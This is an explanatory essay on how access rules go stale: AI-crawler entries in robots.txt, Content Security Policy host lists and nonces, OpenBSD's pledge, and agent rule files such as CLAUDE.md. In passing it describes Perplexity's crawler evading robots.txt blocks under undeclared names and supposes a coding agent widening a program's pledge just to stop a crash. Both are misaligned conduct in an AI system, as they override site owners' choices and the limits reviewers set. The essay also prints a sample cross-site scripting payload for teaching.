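*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024), the best-known audit, examined 14,000 web domains whose text AI companies use for training. In April 2023, hardly any of this text came from sites that restricted AI crawlers. A year later, according to *terms.txt* (2026), restrictions covered more than 5% of it, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained domains. The gap suggests that rules appeared mainly on sites that someone was looking after. If a site has no rule, its owner may be happy to have it crawled, or may have stopped paying attention to it.

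Keeping up with the names of AI crawlers has also become harder. Liu and colleagues (2024) compiled a list of 24 names for *Somesite I Used To Crawl*. A year later, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) had 63 in *Is Misinformation More Open?*. They combined four sources, including Liu's study, so part of the increase comes from a more thorough search. Still, if researchers need four sources to compile a list, a typical website owner is unlikely to have a complete one.

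Mehri and colleagues took the most recent detailed sample. On October 7, 2026, they read the robots.txt files of Y Combinator-backed startups that sell to businesses or work in finance. Of the 569 sites that returned a usable response, 102 named at least one AI crawler and 18 blocked at least one training crawler.

Only two of those 18 blocked all seven training crawlers that the researchers checked, and at least seven left GPTBot open. Some owners of the other 16 may have wanted to block a particular crawler, since the most frequently blocked was Bytespider, from TikTok's parent company ByteDance. Others may have used an old list of crawlers. In the same sample, 98 files named GPTBot but only 81 named OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, so at least 17 named GPTBot without OAI-SearchBot. Those files may have been written before OpenAI introduced OAI-SearchBot, or their owners may have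 cared only about training.

These companies want people to find them, so the results are weak evidence about news publishers. The researchers also sell a service that measures how visible companies are in AI answers. TechnologyChecker studied a broader set of sites, using data from the internet company Cloudflare. The share of robots.txt files that blocked GPTBot from the whole site rose from 7.15% to 8.11% in the year to September 2026, while explicit permissions for GPTBot grew faster.

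None of these studies measured how many rules are stale, because that would require asking owners what they want now. The closest thing to a count is 404 Media's figure of "hundreds", which was given without a total to compare it with.

An owner can disallow all crawlers and then make exceptions for a few chosen ones, which makes the site a closed system in Sandhu and Samarati's sense. This avoids having to list each new crawler by name. New training crawlers are disallowed by default, but so are new search engines, and the owner won't be notified when one is turned away. Liu and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of consistently popular sites had a general rule against all crawlers.

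### Letting a company maintain the entries

Cloudflare delivers web pages for many sites, so it can change the robots.txt file that crawlers receive. In July 2025, it offered to create and manage its customers' entries for AI crawlers (Cloudflare, 2025). If a site has no robots.txt file, Cloudflare serves one with rules against known AI crawlers. If the site already has one, Cloudflare adds its own entries above the existing ones and serves the combined file.

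Suppose 1,000 sites want to refuse AI training and AI companies introduce five new training crawlers. If each owner maintains their own robots.txt file, the owners need to make 5,000 edits in total. If Cloudflare manages the files, its staff add five names and the owners do nothing. Each site still publishes the rules, but a central team keeps them current.

But the old entries stay in the file and can cancel the new ones. If the recipe site's owner once wrote "Allow: /" for GPTBot and Cloudflare now adds "Disallow: /" for the same name, a crawler that follows RFC 9309 merges the two groups. When an Allow and a Disallow are equally specific, the crawler follows the Allow, so GPTBot may still fetch the whole site.

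Cloudflare's staff know the crawlers' names better than most site owners do, but they don't know what each owner wants. *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults* describes a newer signal, in the robots.txt files Cloudflare manages, that states what a crawler may do with a page after reading it. The default lets crawlers index and link to the page but not reproduce it. An owner who wants AI assistants to quote their recipes in full might never learn that their file now discourages this.

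There is little evidence on how many sites use Cloudflare's managed section in robots.txt. Among the 496 files that Mehri and colleagues could parse, only one contained the markers that Cloudflare puts around that section. The sample was of startups that want publicity, which are unlikely to be keen to block crawlers, so the share among publishers could be much higher.

More customers have chosen to block crawlers. Over a million had turned on Cloudflare's one-click block by mid-2025, according to *Cloudflare's managed robots.txt and ad-aware AI bot blocking*, a summary of the company's figures. The block refuses requests from AI crawlers instead of publishing a preference. Cloudflare's *Declare your AIndependence* explains that the company updates the block automatically as its staff identify new crawlers by their behavior. Blocking also helps with crawlers that ignore robots.txt, which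 editing the file cannot stop.

### Crawlers that ignore a current file

An owner who finds AI crawlers in the server's log has to work out whether the file is out of date or the crawler disobeyed it:

| What the log shows | Likely problem | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| A crawler with no group of its own fetched the recipes | The file is out of date | Adding the name |
| GPTBot fetched a page an hour after the owner closed it | GPTBot may be using an old copy of the file | Waiting |
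| GPTBot is still fetching the page a week later | GPTBot isn't obeying the file | Blocking it on the network |
| Visitors with ordinary browser names fetched thousands of pages | A crawler may be hiding its name | Detecting it by its behavior |

*terms.txt* recounts an example of the last case. In August 2025, Cloudflare documented that the AI search company Perplexity was fetching pages from sites that had blocked its declared crawler, using undeclared names and changing network addresses. A company can control its own AI agents more easily in this respect, because it can make them log in with accounts it issues.

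*Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) tested programs that fetch a page when a user asks a question. Only Anthropic's requested robots.txt, so it makes no difference to the others whether the file is current. When the researchers asked Anthropic's program about a new page every ten minutes, it requested the file again after 60 to 70 minutes in both runs. A new rule can therefore take about an hour to reach it, which is negligible compared with the years an outdated name can stay in a file.

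The share of crawlers' requests that go to robots.txt doesn't show whether they follow its rules, and a low share can make disobedience look worse than it is. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that crawlers from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI made about a billion requests to more than 50 publisher properties in 30 days, and that only 0.15% of these were for robots.txt. That is still about 1.5 million requests, or up to 1,000 per property per day, and a crawler that rereads the file every hour needs only 24. The percentage is low mostly because the crawlers fetched many pages each time they read the file.

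### Naming purposes instead of crawlers

Most owners care more about what happens to their pages than about which program collects them. Cloudflare's managed robots.txt files can include a line called Content-Signal, with separate preferences for search, use in AI answers and training. Mehri and colleagues found such a line on 26 of the 569 sites they studied but didn't test whether any crawler acts on it.

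The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, has been working on a common version for nearly two years. One draft defines the purposes and another explains how to attach preferences to pages. Both were due to become proposed standards in August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)* page, but they have not. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) reports that the working group has made progress on defining "AI training" and has provisionally agreed on most of a definition of "search", but is still arguing about uses such as retrieving a page to answer a question.

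On October 30, 2026, four large companies backed a simpler proposal by Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley suggests an ordinary robots.txt group with a purpose where the crawler's name would be:

```
User-agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /samples/
```

The group's name doesn't belong to any crawler. Every participating company looks for the group and treats it as a preference about training, which in this case is not to train on anything except the samples. Kelley's proposal adds only a new name because Google's software discards lines it doesn't recognize, as *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* explains (Sasson, 2026).

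Once this group is in place, nobody would have to edit robots.txt for the five new training crawlers in the earlier example, provided that the crawlers' operators take part. But each of the 1,000 owners has to add the group first. Sasson notes that no existing rule, including an asterisk group, counts as this preference, so an unmaintained site will gain nothing. OpenAI promises in *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* that its existing crawler controls will continue to work.

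Microsoft will honor the group from February 1, 2027, and Google plans to do so early that year, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic has begun building support and OpenAI expects to follow within months, but neither has given a date. Abu-Fadel reports that Meta has made no commitment.

The draft has no formal standing at the IETF, though Cooper thinks adoption by companies this large could make it a standard in practice. Alex Springer, of the publishers' coalition SPUR, objects that it permits training unless an owner opts out, so it includes every inattentive owner by default. Paul Bannister, of the media company Raptive, told reporters that the companies haven't promised to stop buying material from other scrapers. Cooper regrets that the draft has no matching signal for search, and points out that the industry has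 shifted its attention from training to using pages in live answers. An owner who opts out of training today could therefore have an up-to-date file that doesn't cover the use they would mind most.

The same group will also have different effects at different companies. At Google, it will keep a site out of Gemini answers that cite web pages, Rijo explains, while Microsoft lets owners make separate choices about training and live answers. Owners no longer have to keep track of crawlers' names, but they do have to follow what each company means by "training."

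Preferences about how pages may be used can also go stale if a company stops reading them. Microsoft currently lets sites limit AI use of their pages with two older settings, NoArchive and NoCache. On March 1, 2027, it will stop treating these settings as an AI opt-out, and site owners who haven't switched to the new controls by then will lose their opt-out at Microsoft even if their sites haven't changed.

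## Browser script policies and OpenBSD program restrictions that moved into the code

Browsers enforce the rules a website sends about its own pages, whereas crawlers can ignore robots.txt. One set of these rules, the Content Security Policy (CSP), controls which scripts, or pieces of code, the browser may run as part of a page. Scripts can read what visitors type and act through their accounts, so attackers try to get their own scripts into other people's pages. This is called cross-site scripting, and it needs a bug, such as a comment form that accepts code as well as text.

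Site owners originally wrote a Content Security Policy (CSP) as a list of servers that scripts may come from. A newer method marks each approved script in the page's own code. The operating system OpenBSD made a similar change in 2016. It dropped a tool that kept each program's restrictions in a separate file, and programs began declaring their restrictions in their own code.

### One page under two policies

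Suppose the recipe site loads a timer from its own server and star ratings from another company. Its policy and the two script tags in the page might look like this:

```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'self' https://widgets.example; object-src 'none'

<script src="/timer.js"></script>
<script src="https://widgets.example/ratings.js"></script>
```

The word 'self' stands for the recipe site's own server, and the last part of the policy blocks plug-ins. If a bug lets a commenter add a tag that loads a script from evil.example, the browser won't run it because that host isn't on the list.

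But suppose widgets.example also has an address that returns the ratings as a script and lets whoever requests it choose how the script begins. This was once a common way to share data between sites. The commenter can then add this tag:

```
<script src="https://widgets.example/data?callback=alert(1)//"></script>
```

The server returns a script that starts with "alert(1)//". The browser runs the first part, which only shows a message, and skips everything after the two slashes. A real attacker would run something more harmful. The policy allows the script because it comes from widgets.example.

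The ratings company may have added that address a year after the recipe site listed the company's host. The address does no harm on the company's own site, so the company has no reason to remove it. The rule still names the right host, but that host now serves something the rule's author never considered.

The newer kind of policy uses a nonce, a random value that the server makes up each time it sends the page:

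```
Content-Security-Policy: script-src 'nonce-k7Qz2mXw'; object-src 'none'

<script nonce="k7Qz2mXw" src="/timer.js"></script>
<script nonce="k7Qz2mXw" src="https://widgets.example/ratings.js"></script>
```

The commenter can't predict the nonce, so the browser refuses the commenter's tag whichever host it names. The permission is now part of the tag that loads the script:

| Change | With the host list | With nonces |
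|---|---|---|
| The site stops showing ratings | Someone has to take widgets.example off the list; otherwise an over-grant | Deleting the tag deletes the permission |
| The site adds a script from a new host | Someone has to list the host; otherwise the browser blocks the script | The programmer has to put the nonce on the tag; otherwise the browser blocks the script |
| The ratings company adds an unsafe address | A commenter's tag can use it | A commenter's tag has no nonce |
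| The ratings company changes ratings.js itself | The new version runs | The new version runs |

Nonces don't help in the last case, because they approve whatever the address returns. A site can also give the tag a hash, a fingerprint of the file's exact contents, and the browser then refuses any other version. The Web Almanac's *Security* chapter for 2025 found such hashes on about 26% of desktop pages. However, the browser also wrongly blocks every legitimate update to the file until someone changes the hash.

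### What Google found in 26,011 policies

For *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (2016), Weichselbaum, Spagnuolo and colleagues searched Google's index of about 106 billion web pages and found 26,011 distinct Content Security Policies, 94.7% of which gave no real protection against cross-site scripting.

Of the 22,425 policies meant to stop cross-site scripting, 87.6% contained the keyword "unsafe-inline" without a nonce, which is a more basic problem than an unsafe host. This keyword lets the browser run any script written directly into the page, including an attacker's. Sites use it because their own pages contain such scripts.

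The 2,437 stricter policies, which had neither this keyword nor a blanket permission for all hosts, are a better test of host lists. Of these, 41.7% still listed at least one host with unsafe content. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers' automated search covered only two common kinds of unsafe content: addresses like the one in the recipe example, and copies of AngularJS, a popular library that can run instructions it finds in a page's ordinary markup. An attacker can load AngularJS from any listed host that has a copy.

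The median policy listed 12 hosts. If each host independently had a 10% chance of serving something unsafe, a list of 12 would have a 72% chance (1 − 0.9¹²) of including at least one unsafe host. In practice, the researchers could get past 94.8% of the policies with 12 entries. One reason is that many sites list the same popular hosts, and 14 of the 15 most popular had unsafe content, though for two of them an attacker could use it only if the policy also contained another risky keyword.

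Listing exact addresses instead of whole hosts doesn't solve the problem either. For privacy reasons, browsers ignore the path in an address after a redirect, so an attacker can often use a redirecting page to reach other files on the same host.

Weichselbaum and colleagues looked at each policy once, as Wool did with firewalls, so their figures don't show how many hosts became unsafe after a site listed them.

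The paper describes the upkeep of one policy, for Google Maps Activities, which had 4 million monthly users. Google introduced a list of allowed hosts in February 2015 and had to make five major changes that year as the application and its libraries changed. The list grew to 15 long addresses, at least one of which was still unsafe. The team then switched to nonces alone and had made no further changes when the paper was published.

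That is only one application, and the period without changes was probably less than a year. The switch also took unusually little work because the page's scripts already had nonces. Weichselbaum and colleagues worked at Google and were proposing an addition to the standard, called "strict-dynamic", that made the switch practical. Scripts often load other scripts that lack the nonce, and strict-dynamic lets an approved script pass its permission on to the scripts it loads.

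### Seven years of host lists

In *Complex Security Policy?*, Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020) used the Internet Archive's copies of web pages to track how 10,000 popular sites used Content Security Policy (CSP) from 2012 to 2018. By December 2018, 1,032 of the sites enforced a CSP, but only 421 of these tried to control scripts. The others used CSP for simpler jobs, such as making browsers load everything over encrypted connections.

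Airbnb's policy shows how much work it can take to maintain a script list. The company began in November 2014 with 17 hosts in a test mode, in which browsers report violations without blocking anything. It enforced a policy in May 2015, switched it off eight days later and brought it back after two weeks. Airbnb changed the policy 222 times over the next two and a half years, by Roth and colleagues' count. The changes added and removed hashes of scripts in Airbnb's own pages, but the policy gave little protection because it allowed scripts from any encrypted host throughout. Airbnb did not settle on a policy with a limited list of hosts until March 2018.

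By the end of 2018, 227 sites that had used CSP for at least a month had stopped using it, including 79 that had used it for a year or more. Another 233 sites tested a policy for their content but never enforced a CSP of any kind.

A host list can also become unsafe when a domain name on it expires, even if the policy and the host's software stay the same. Whoever buys the name inherits its permission to run scripts, much as Jane Doe inherited John Doe's access. Of the 373 sites with named hosts on their script lists, 50 (13%) listed a domain open to abuse because it was unregistered, misspelled or pointed to a private network address. For 39 days, the restaurant site Zomato listed a domain that anybody could have registered, and for seven months the credit company Experian listed "optmster.com", apparently a typo. Roth and colleagues don't report that anyone exploited these domains.

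*Semantics-Based Analysis of Content Security Policy Deployment* found that site owners don't regularly update their policies to ban insecure practices. Airbnb's 222 changes are consistent with this, because edits that keep a page working don't necessarily make it safer.

GitHub kept a strict host list. It started in 2013 with five hosts, stopped using Google Analytics the next year and moved all its scripts to its own servers. By the end of the study, its list of script sources had one entry. A central list is much easier to maintain if the same organization controls everything on it, but most sites want some scripts from other companies.

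### Why old sites keep their old policies

In 2018, only 24 of the 478 sites that controlled scripts used nonces at any point. Nonces are more common now. Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found them in 24.7% of the 170,057 policies it collected from 819,002 sites in June 2026. The Web Almanac for 2025 found a CSP on 21.9% of sites, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Of the policies that controlled scripts, about 20% had nonces and 92% had unsafe-inline. Browsers ignore unsafe-inline if the policy also has a nonce, but at least 72% of these policies had unsafe-inline without one.

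Report URI found unsafe-inline in only 46.8% of policies, probably in part because it included policies that don't mention scripts. The company sells CSP monitoring software, so it benefits if policies look weak. But both counts suggest that a large share of sites with a CSP still allow an attacker's script to run.

Old code is the main obstacle to removing unsafe-inline. A site's owner has to find every script written into its pages, including any that colleagues in other departments added recently. Some of these scripts are event handlers, such as code inside a button or an image that runs when somebody clicks it. A nonce can't approve an event handler, so a programmer has to rewrite each one. Roth and colleagues found event handlers on the start pages of 180 of the 378 sites that still used unsafe-inline in December 2018. Even Flickr, which had the staff to do the work, turned nonces on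 and off three times before keeping them.

Old browsers add to the upkeep. Pinterest adopted nonces and strict-dynamic in 2017, but its host list kept growing because some visitors' browsers didn't support strict-dynamic and still needed the list.

Nonces can also end up on scripts that nobody approved. Many sites build pages from templates, and software can add the nonces automatically. This is safe if the software adds them to the template's script tags before it inserts visitors' comments. If it adds them to every script tag in the finished page, a script that an attacker put in a comment gets one too. Adding nonces automatically also means that nobody has to decide whether a script belongs on the page.

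De Ryck tells web developers in *Demystifying CSP for modern applications* that nonces must be different on every page load. Sites sometimes break this rule by accident when a cache stores a finished page and sends everyone the same copy. A malicious commenter can then read the nonce in the page and put it on their own script tag.

A security team also loses some control when it drops the host list, because any programmer can put a nonce on a script from any host. Weichselbaum and colleagues suggest sending two policies, one with hosts and one with nonces, since browsers run a script only if both allow it. The central team can then rule out hosts it distrusts while programmers approve individual scripts. An outdated host left on the list does much less harm, because an attacker's script would still need the nonce. But the page will still break if a host it needs is missing from the list,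 so the team must keep the list up to date.

### OpenBSD drops its policy files

OpenBSD is a free operating system whose developers emphasize security. Programs use system calls to the kernel, the core of the operating system, for tasks such as opening a file or connecting to the network. In 2002, OpenBSD added systrace, which could check these calls against a policy file for each program. An administrator could restrict a program without changing its code, but had to update its policy file whenever a new version made different calls.

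In April 2016, OpenBSD's developers took systrace out of the system with a note that its replacement, pledge, was "the glorious future that awaits". With pledge, the restriction is a line in the program's own source code. A program that counts the words in a file might contain this one:

```
pledge("stdio rpath", NULL);
```

The first word covers basic operations, such as reading from files that are already open, and the second allows the program to open files for reading. OpenBSD's *pledge(2)* manual page lists about three dozen such groups of operations. After this line runs, the program can give up more access but can't get any back. If an attacker takes over the word counter with a specially made file, the attacker's code can't connect to the network.

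The developers disliked how much work the older methods required. Nicholas Marriott had written a new version of `file`, a small program that identifies file types, and restricting it with systrace took 300 lines of code. In a 2015 presentation, OpenBSD's founder, Theo de Raadt, called the OpenBSD systrace mechanism "terrible" and said it got the developers "riled up". He also disliked seccomp, the Linux equivalent, in which a small filter program decides whether to allow each system call. The website isopenbsdsecu.re quotes him complaining that this means writing "a program to observe your program".

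Keeping policies in separate files was only part of the trouble with systrace. Naming individual calls was also laborious, even in code, as the 300 lines for `file` show. Because pledge changed both where the rules were kept and the terms they were written in, its success doesn't show how much the move alone contributed.

Pledge was a success within OpenBSD. For the first release with pledge, the developers adapted 453 of the 707 programs in the base system, according to the release notes that Florian quotes in *The OpenBSD pledge*. Florian found only 14 programs listed for Capsicum, a similar system on FreeBSD. In *A Measurement Study on the Adoption of Pledges and Unveils*, Ruohonen, Sierszecki and Tiwari (2026) followed 19 OpenBSD releases and found that adoption grew roughly linearly. (Unveil is a companion to pledge that limits which files and folders a program can see.) They conclude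 that adopting such restrictions isn't necessarily as troublesome as earlier research suggests.

### When a program exceeds its pledge

Suppose a programmer changes the word counter to fetch web pages but forgets to update its pledge. The first time the program tries to connect, the kernel normally kills it and saves a record of what it was doing, so the programmer will probably notice within minutes of writing the feature. Because the pledge is in the program's source code, the correction appears in the same set of changes as the feature, and a colleague who reviews them can ask why a word counter needs the internet.

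Unlike the administrators in Xu and colleagues' forum cases, a programmer who sees the crash knows what the program was supposed to do and can change the program instead of the rule.

In *going full pledge* (2015), the developer Unangst gives the example of `patch`, a program that applies a list of edits to a file. For lists in one old format, `patch` ran the text editor `ed`, which can start other programs, so a malicious list could run whatever its author liked. When the developers added pledge, they rewrote `patch` to make these edits without starting any other program. Unangst doubts that a systrace policy would have helped, because people wrote those policies to permit whatever a program normally did, and `patch` normally ran `ed`.

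Crashes are useful because they're hard to ignore. Part of `iked`, which sets up encrypted connections, had been trying to open a file it couldn't reach. When the attempt failed, the program harmlessly printed a number instead of a name. Nobody fixed this until pledge turned the failure into a crash.

However, a program crashes only if its pledge is too narrow. If the programmer later removes the web feature but leaves the network permission in place, the word counter will keep working even though it no longer needs the network. The programmer may notice the leftover permission, because it is in the same source code as the feature. With nonces, deleting a script's tag also deletes its permission, but pledge has no equivalent. None of the adoption figures measure how many programs declare more permissions than they use.

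Tests also catch problems only in the code they run. If the word counter needs the network just once a year, to renew a license, the crash will probably happen on a user's computer.

Fixing a crash in some programs can widen access for others. Programs built to measure their own speed used to crash at exit because the basic group, "stdio", didn't include a call they needed. In June 2023, OpenBSD's developers added a restricted form of that call to the group, which made it available to every program that declares "stdio".

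The groups can become outdated. One of them, "tmppath", gave programs access to temporary files. Removing it looked complicated, so the developers kept it for years after they had designed unveil as a better solution. When they tried to remove it in early 2026, they took about two weeks to change every use in the base system and in 18 outside programs packaged for OpenBSD (OpenBSD, 2026). They could search the source code for the word, so they didn't need users to report problems.

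A private program that still requests "tmppath" now gets an error from pledge. Its owner will find out if the program stops at the error, but if the program ignores the error, it will keep running without that restriction.

### System-call lists for containers

A container packages a program with the system libraries it needs so the program can run on different machines. The container software Docker normally applies a seccomp list of permitted system calls to each container. The list comes from the machine that runs the container, so the program's developers usually don't control it.

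In 2021, a new version of glibc, the standard system library on most Linux systems, started using a newer system call, clone3, to start threads, which let a program do several things at once. To support older kernels, glibc would use the old call if the kernel returned an error meaning that clone3 didn't exist. But clone3 wasn't on Docker's list of allowed calls, so the kernel returned a permission error instead. glibc didn't try the old call after that error, and programs in containers with the new library couldn't start threads.

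The programs were doing nothing new, and their own code may not have changed. Docker's developers fixed the problem by having the filter return "no such call" for clone3, so the library fell back to the older call. They didn't simply permit clone3 because it passes its options in memory that a seccomp filter can't read. But the fix helped only on machines whose administrators installed the update. In the meantime, a common workaround was to switch off the whole list for the container.

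OpenBSD also has a central policy, because the kernel needs a list of which system calls belong to "stdio" and the other groups. But the people who add system calls maintain that list. When they added kqueue1 in August 2023, they updated the kernel's pledge code in the same set of changes. The call is now part of "stdio", and programs that declare that group didn't need edits. OpenBSD's developers can do this because they maintain the kernel, the system library and the base programs together, while Docker's developers control neither glibc nor the programs in the containers.

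### Programs that nobody can or will edit

Such restrictions are much rarer outside OpenBSD's own programs. Alhindi and Hallett (2024), in *Sandboxing Adoption in Open Source Ecosystems*, looked for pledge, unveil, seccomp and two similar mechanisms in all the packages of four open-source operating systems. Fewer than 1% of packages used any of them directly, though many more did so indirectly. Most of these packages have their own authors, each of whom would have to decide to add the restrictions.

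Restricting a large program can take considerable work. A program that needs the network at one moment and private files at another has to declare both, unless its developers split it into parts. In *Pledge, and Unveil, in OpenBSD*, the OpenBSD developer Beck describes how the program that sets the computer's clock runs as three processes, each with its own pledge: one talks to time servers, one looks up their addresses and one changes the time. OpenBSD's developers also restricted the Chrome browser this way, but Chrome's designers had already divided it into processes.

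Programs without available source code are even harder to restrict. Mattner (2017), in *ASLR and PIE disabled by default*, found OpenBSD's removal of systrace perplexing because users can't change the code of the software that most needs watching. Such software can only be restricted from outside. Pledge lets one program set limits for another that it starts, but Beck said this was not easy to use. Without such limits, the new program starts unrestricted and, in the manual's words, "hopefully makes a new pledge soon".

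Pledge also relies on an honest author. It protects users if an attacker takes over a well-meant program, but a malicious programmer can declare every group of system calls or leave out the pledge call. A company that declares what its own tool will do could likewise permit the tool more than it needs.

The same problem arises if an AI agent maintains the code. The agent's quickest way to get a crashed program running again may be to add the missing word to the pledge, whether or not the program should have that access. Someone has to read the list of changes to notice the new word.

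## Rule files for coding agents

A coding agent starts each session without any memory of the project. It doesn't know which command runs the tests, or that the team stores prices in whole cents, unless it works this out again or somebody has written it down. Developers therefore keep standing instructions in a rule file, a text file that the agent reads at the start of its work. The most common names are CLAUDE.md, for Anthropic's Claude Code, and AGENTS.md, for OpenAI's Codex and several other agents. The rule file for an online shop might contain these lines:

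```
- Run the payment tests with `pytest tests/payments`.
- Store prices in whole cents.
- Don't use the old `currency` library. We are replacing it.
- Never delete anything in `backups/`.
```

The rule file sits in the repository, the project folder that holds the code and its full history of changes, so it is a kind of attached rule. But a file at the top of the repository covers the whole project, and a programmer who moves the payment tests to another folder has little reason to open it.

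The model reads all four lines as advice. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports that Claude Code adds a note that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". The note is only more text, so the model can still overlook the last line, and the backups would then be lost.

Ordinary code enforces permission settings and hooks. Permission settings list the commands an agent may run without asking and those it may never run. A hook is a small program that runs at a fixed point, such as before every command, and can block the command regardless of the model's reasoning. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (Hassanzadeh Aliabadi, 2026) notes that vendors' guides recommend hooks for hard limits.

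### How the files grow

Developers often write a rule because an agent has just done something wrong. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs*, surveyed 99 developers, and 78% said they edit their rules to correct the AI's mistakes. The researchers also looked for the reasons behind 511 rule changes in open-source projects. Only nine removed a rule because it was obsolete or redundant.

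*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) traced 247,694 instruction lifetimes through the histories of 1,867 public repositories. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over the file's life, and the median file ended with 39. The count rose in about 64% of the repositories and fell in 27%. The firewall lists at Georgia Tech and Wisconsin grew too, but administrators there deleted one line for every two or three they added.

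Wholesale rewrites accounted for 67.2% of instruction removals. Chakrabarti counted a commit (a saved set of changes) as a rewrite if it removed at least three quarters of a file's instructions. The reduction didn't last. In 52 files with a long enough history before and after a rewrite, the median file lost 73.1% of its instructions and then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite.

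### Why some instructions are never deleted

The longer an instruction had been in a file, the less likely anyone was to delete it. Chakrabarti thinks this is because people forget what the instruction was for. The developer who wrote "Never delete anything in backups" last week remembers the accident that prompted it and can judge whether it could happen again. A colleague who reads the line a year later can't judge this, because the line doesn't mention the accident.

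The colleague could delete the line and see what happens, but if two instructions guard against the same mistake, each looks unnecessary while the other is there. In the worst case, finding the smallest list that works means trying every combination, and 39 instructions have 2³⁹, or about 550 billion.

The model that follows from this is fairly simple. Let *a* be an instruction's age, counted in commits to the file. The chance that somebody deletes it at age *a*, if it has lasted that long, is

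h(a) = s × e^(−ba)

Here *s* is the chance that the instruction is unnecessary, and e^(−ba) is the chance that somebody can still find the reason for it. The best fit to the repositories is b = 0.222 and s = 0.072, so the chance of finding the reason halves every ln 2 / 0.222 = 3.1 commits. People delete 5.8% of instructions at the first commit after they were added, 2.4% of the remaining ones at the fifth, and 0.8% at the tenth.

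The share of instructions that survive to age *a* is

S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(a))

For small values of h, this product is close to e raised to minus the sum of the h's. If the sum grows without limit, the product goes to zero and every instruction is deleted sooner or later. But each h is only e^(−0.222), or 0.80, times the one before, so the sum is finite:

0.058 + 0.046 + 0.037 + … = 0.058 / (1 − 0.80) ≈ 0.29

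Since e^(−0.29) is about 0.75, roughly three quarters of instructions survive forever. Multiplying out the exact product gives 74.5%.

If developers add *A* instructions per commit, and S(k) is the probability that an instruction survives k commits, the file's expected length after *t* commits is A × (S(0) + S(1) + … + S(t−1)). Once S has settled near 0.745, each further commit adds about 0.745 × A instructions that nobody will ever delete, so the file keeps growing linearly. With two new instructions per commit, it has about 150 permanent instructions after 100 commits and 1,500 after 1,000. If the chance of deletion stayed at 3% per commit instead, the file would level off at about 2 / 0.03 = 67 instructions.

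The 74.5% accounts only for instructions being deleted one at a time, because the model leaves out rewrites. "Never" is also a strong claim for files that averaged about eleven commits each. Chakrabarti tried other curves, including one where the chance of deletion falls more slowly, roughly as a^(−0.19). The sum is infinite for that curve, so files would eventually stop growing. That curve fit the repositories much worse, but the two curves differ most at ages that few of these files had reached.

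### Old rules can be good rules

An instruction may also survive because it is right. Suppose that nobody forgets anything, that 74.5% of instructions are correct and stay for good, and that the other 25.5% are mistakes. If people delete a fifth of the remaining mistakes at each commit, the chance of deletion falls almost exactly as it does in the forgetting model:

| Commits since the instruction was added | Deleted if people forget reasons | Deleted if people remove only mistakes |
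|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 0.9% |

In the last column, every instruction that survives for long is one the file should keep. So we can't conclude from the falling curve that old instructions are stale, and the curve is only weak evidence that people forget. Chakrabarti tested a related explanation, that some instructions are more fragile than others, and it fit badly. But Chakrabarti assumed that fragility varies smoothly, which gives a different curve than two separate groups would.

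Some better evidence for forgetting is that people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's. They may have remembered why they had written them, but they may also just have felt freer to delete their own work.

Other evidence suggests that many of the old instructions were useful. Developers sometimes added back an instruction that the file had once contained, and in 60% of these cases a rewrite had removed it. Chakrabarti also had an agent repeat real tasks from 11 projects with the old and the rewritten files. Its work met 42.1% of the applicable instructions with the old file and 37.5% with the new one, even though those instructions came from the new file. A long rule file isn't necessarily stale, and cutting rules without knowing why they are there can do harm.

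### Writing down the reason

If surplus instructions stay in place because maintainers forget the reasons for them, recording the reasons should help. Chakrabarti tested this on a benchmark of writing tasks whose requirements a program can check, such as "use no commas", so the right list of instructions was known. The experiment hid these requirements. One model did the writing and another maintained its list of instructions. After each round, the maintainer received only vague complaints, such as that the punctuation broke a rule, and could add or delete instructions. A new maintainer with no memory of earlier rounds then took over.

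In one version of the experiment, each instruction had a comment for the next maintainer. The comment recorded the failure that led to the instruction, a guess at the hidden requirement, what would prove the guess wrong, and any earlier guesses that had failed. A program removed the comments before the writing model saw the instructions.

After 51 rounds, the lists without comments were 211.3% longer than they needed to be, and the lists with comments only 1.4%. Both met 44.0% of the hidden requirements, so the comments made the lists shorter but no better. The correct lists averaged only 2.2 instructions, and the lists without comments had 6.6. Chakrabarti ran the 51-round experiment only once, and the results may not apply to a file with 39 instructions and several human authors.

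The form of the comment mattered. In a shorter experiment, structured comments kept the lists slightly shorter than the reference. Lists with free-form notes ended 83.6% too long, about the same as lists with no notes (84.1%), so a note like "important, please keep" probably wouldn't help.

In a small test on real files, a model used the 11 projects' histories to reconstruct the reasons for each instruction in their old files. An agent then pruned the files, deleting 17.1% of the instructions when it had the reasons and 6.0% when it didn't. An agent working from the more heavily pruned files also followed more of the instructions, 44.2% compared with 37.6%.

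Hardly anyone records the reason for an instruction. Only 0.9% of the instructions in the repositories contained a phrase such as "because" or "so that". For the shop's backups, a useful comment might be "The agent deleted the March backup. Remove this rule once backups are on a separate server." A future maintainer could then check whether the backups have moved. The comment can also go stale if the backups move and nobody updates it. Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in deletions and excluding safety instructions from automatic pruning.

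### How many instructions are wrong

Somebody has to compare a rule file with the code to find out how much of it is out of date. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) checked 41,090 file and folder references in rule files from 3,346 open-source projects, and estimated that 2.2% were wrong. READMEs, which are written for people, had a similar rate of 3.5%.

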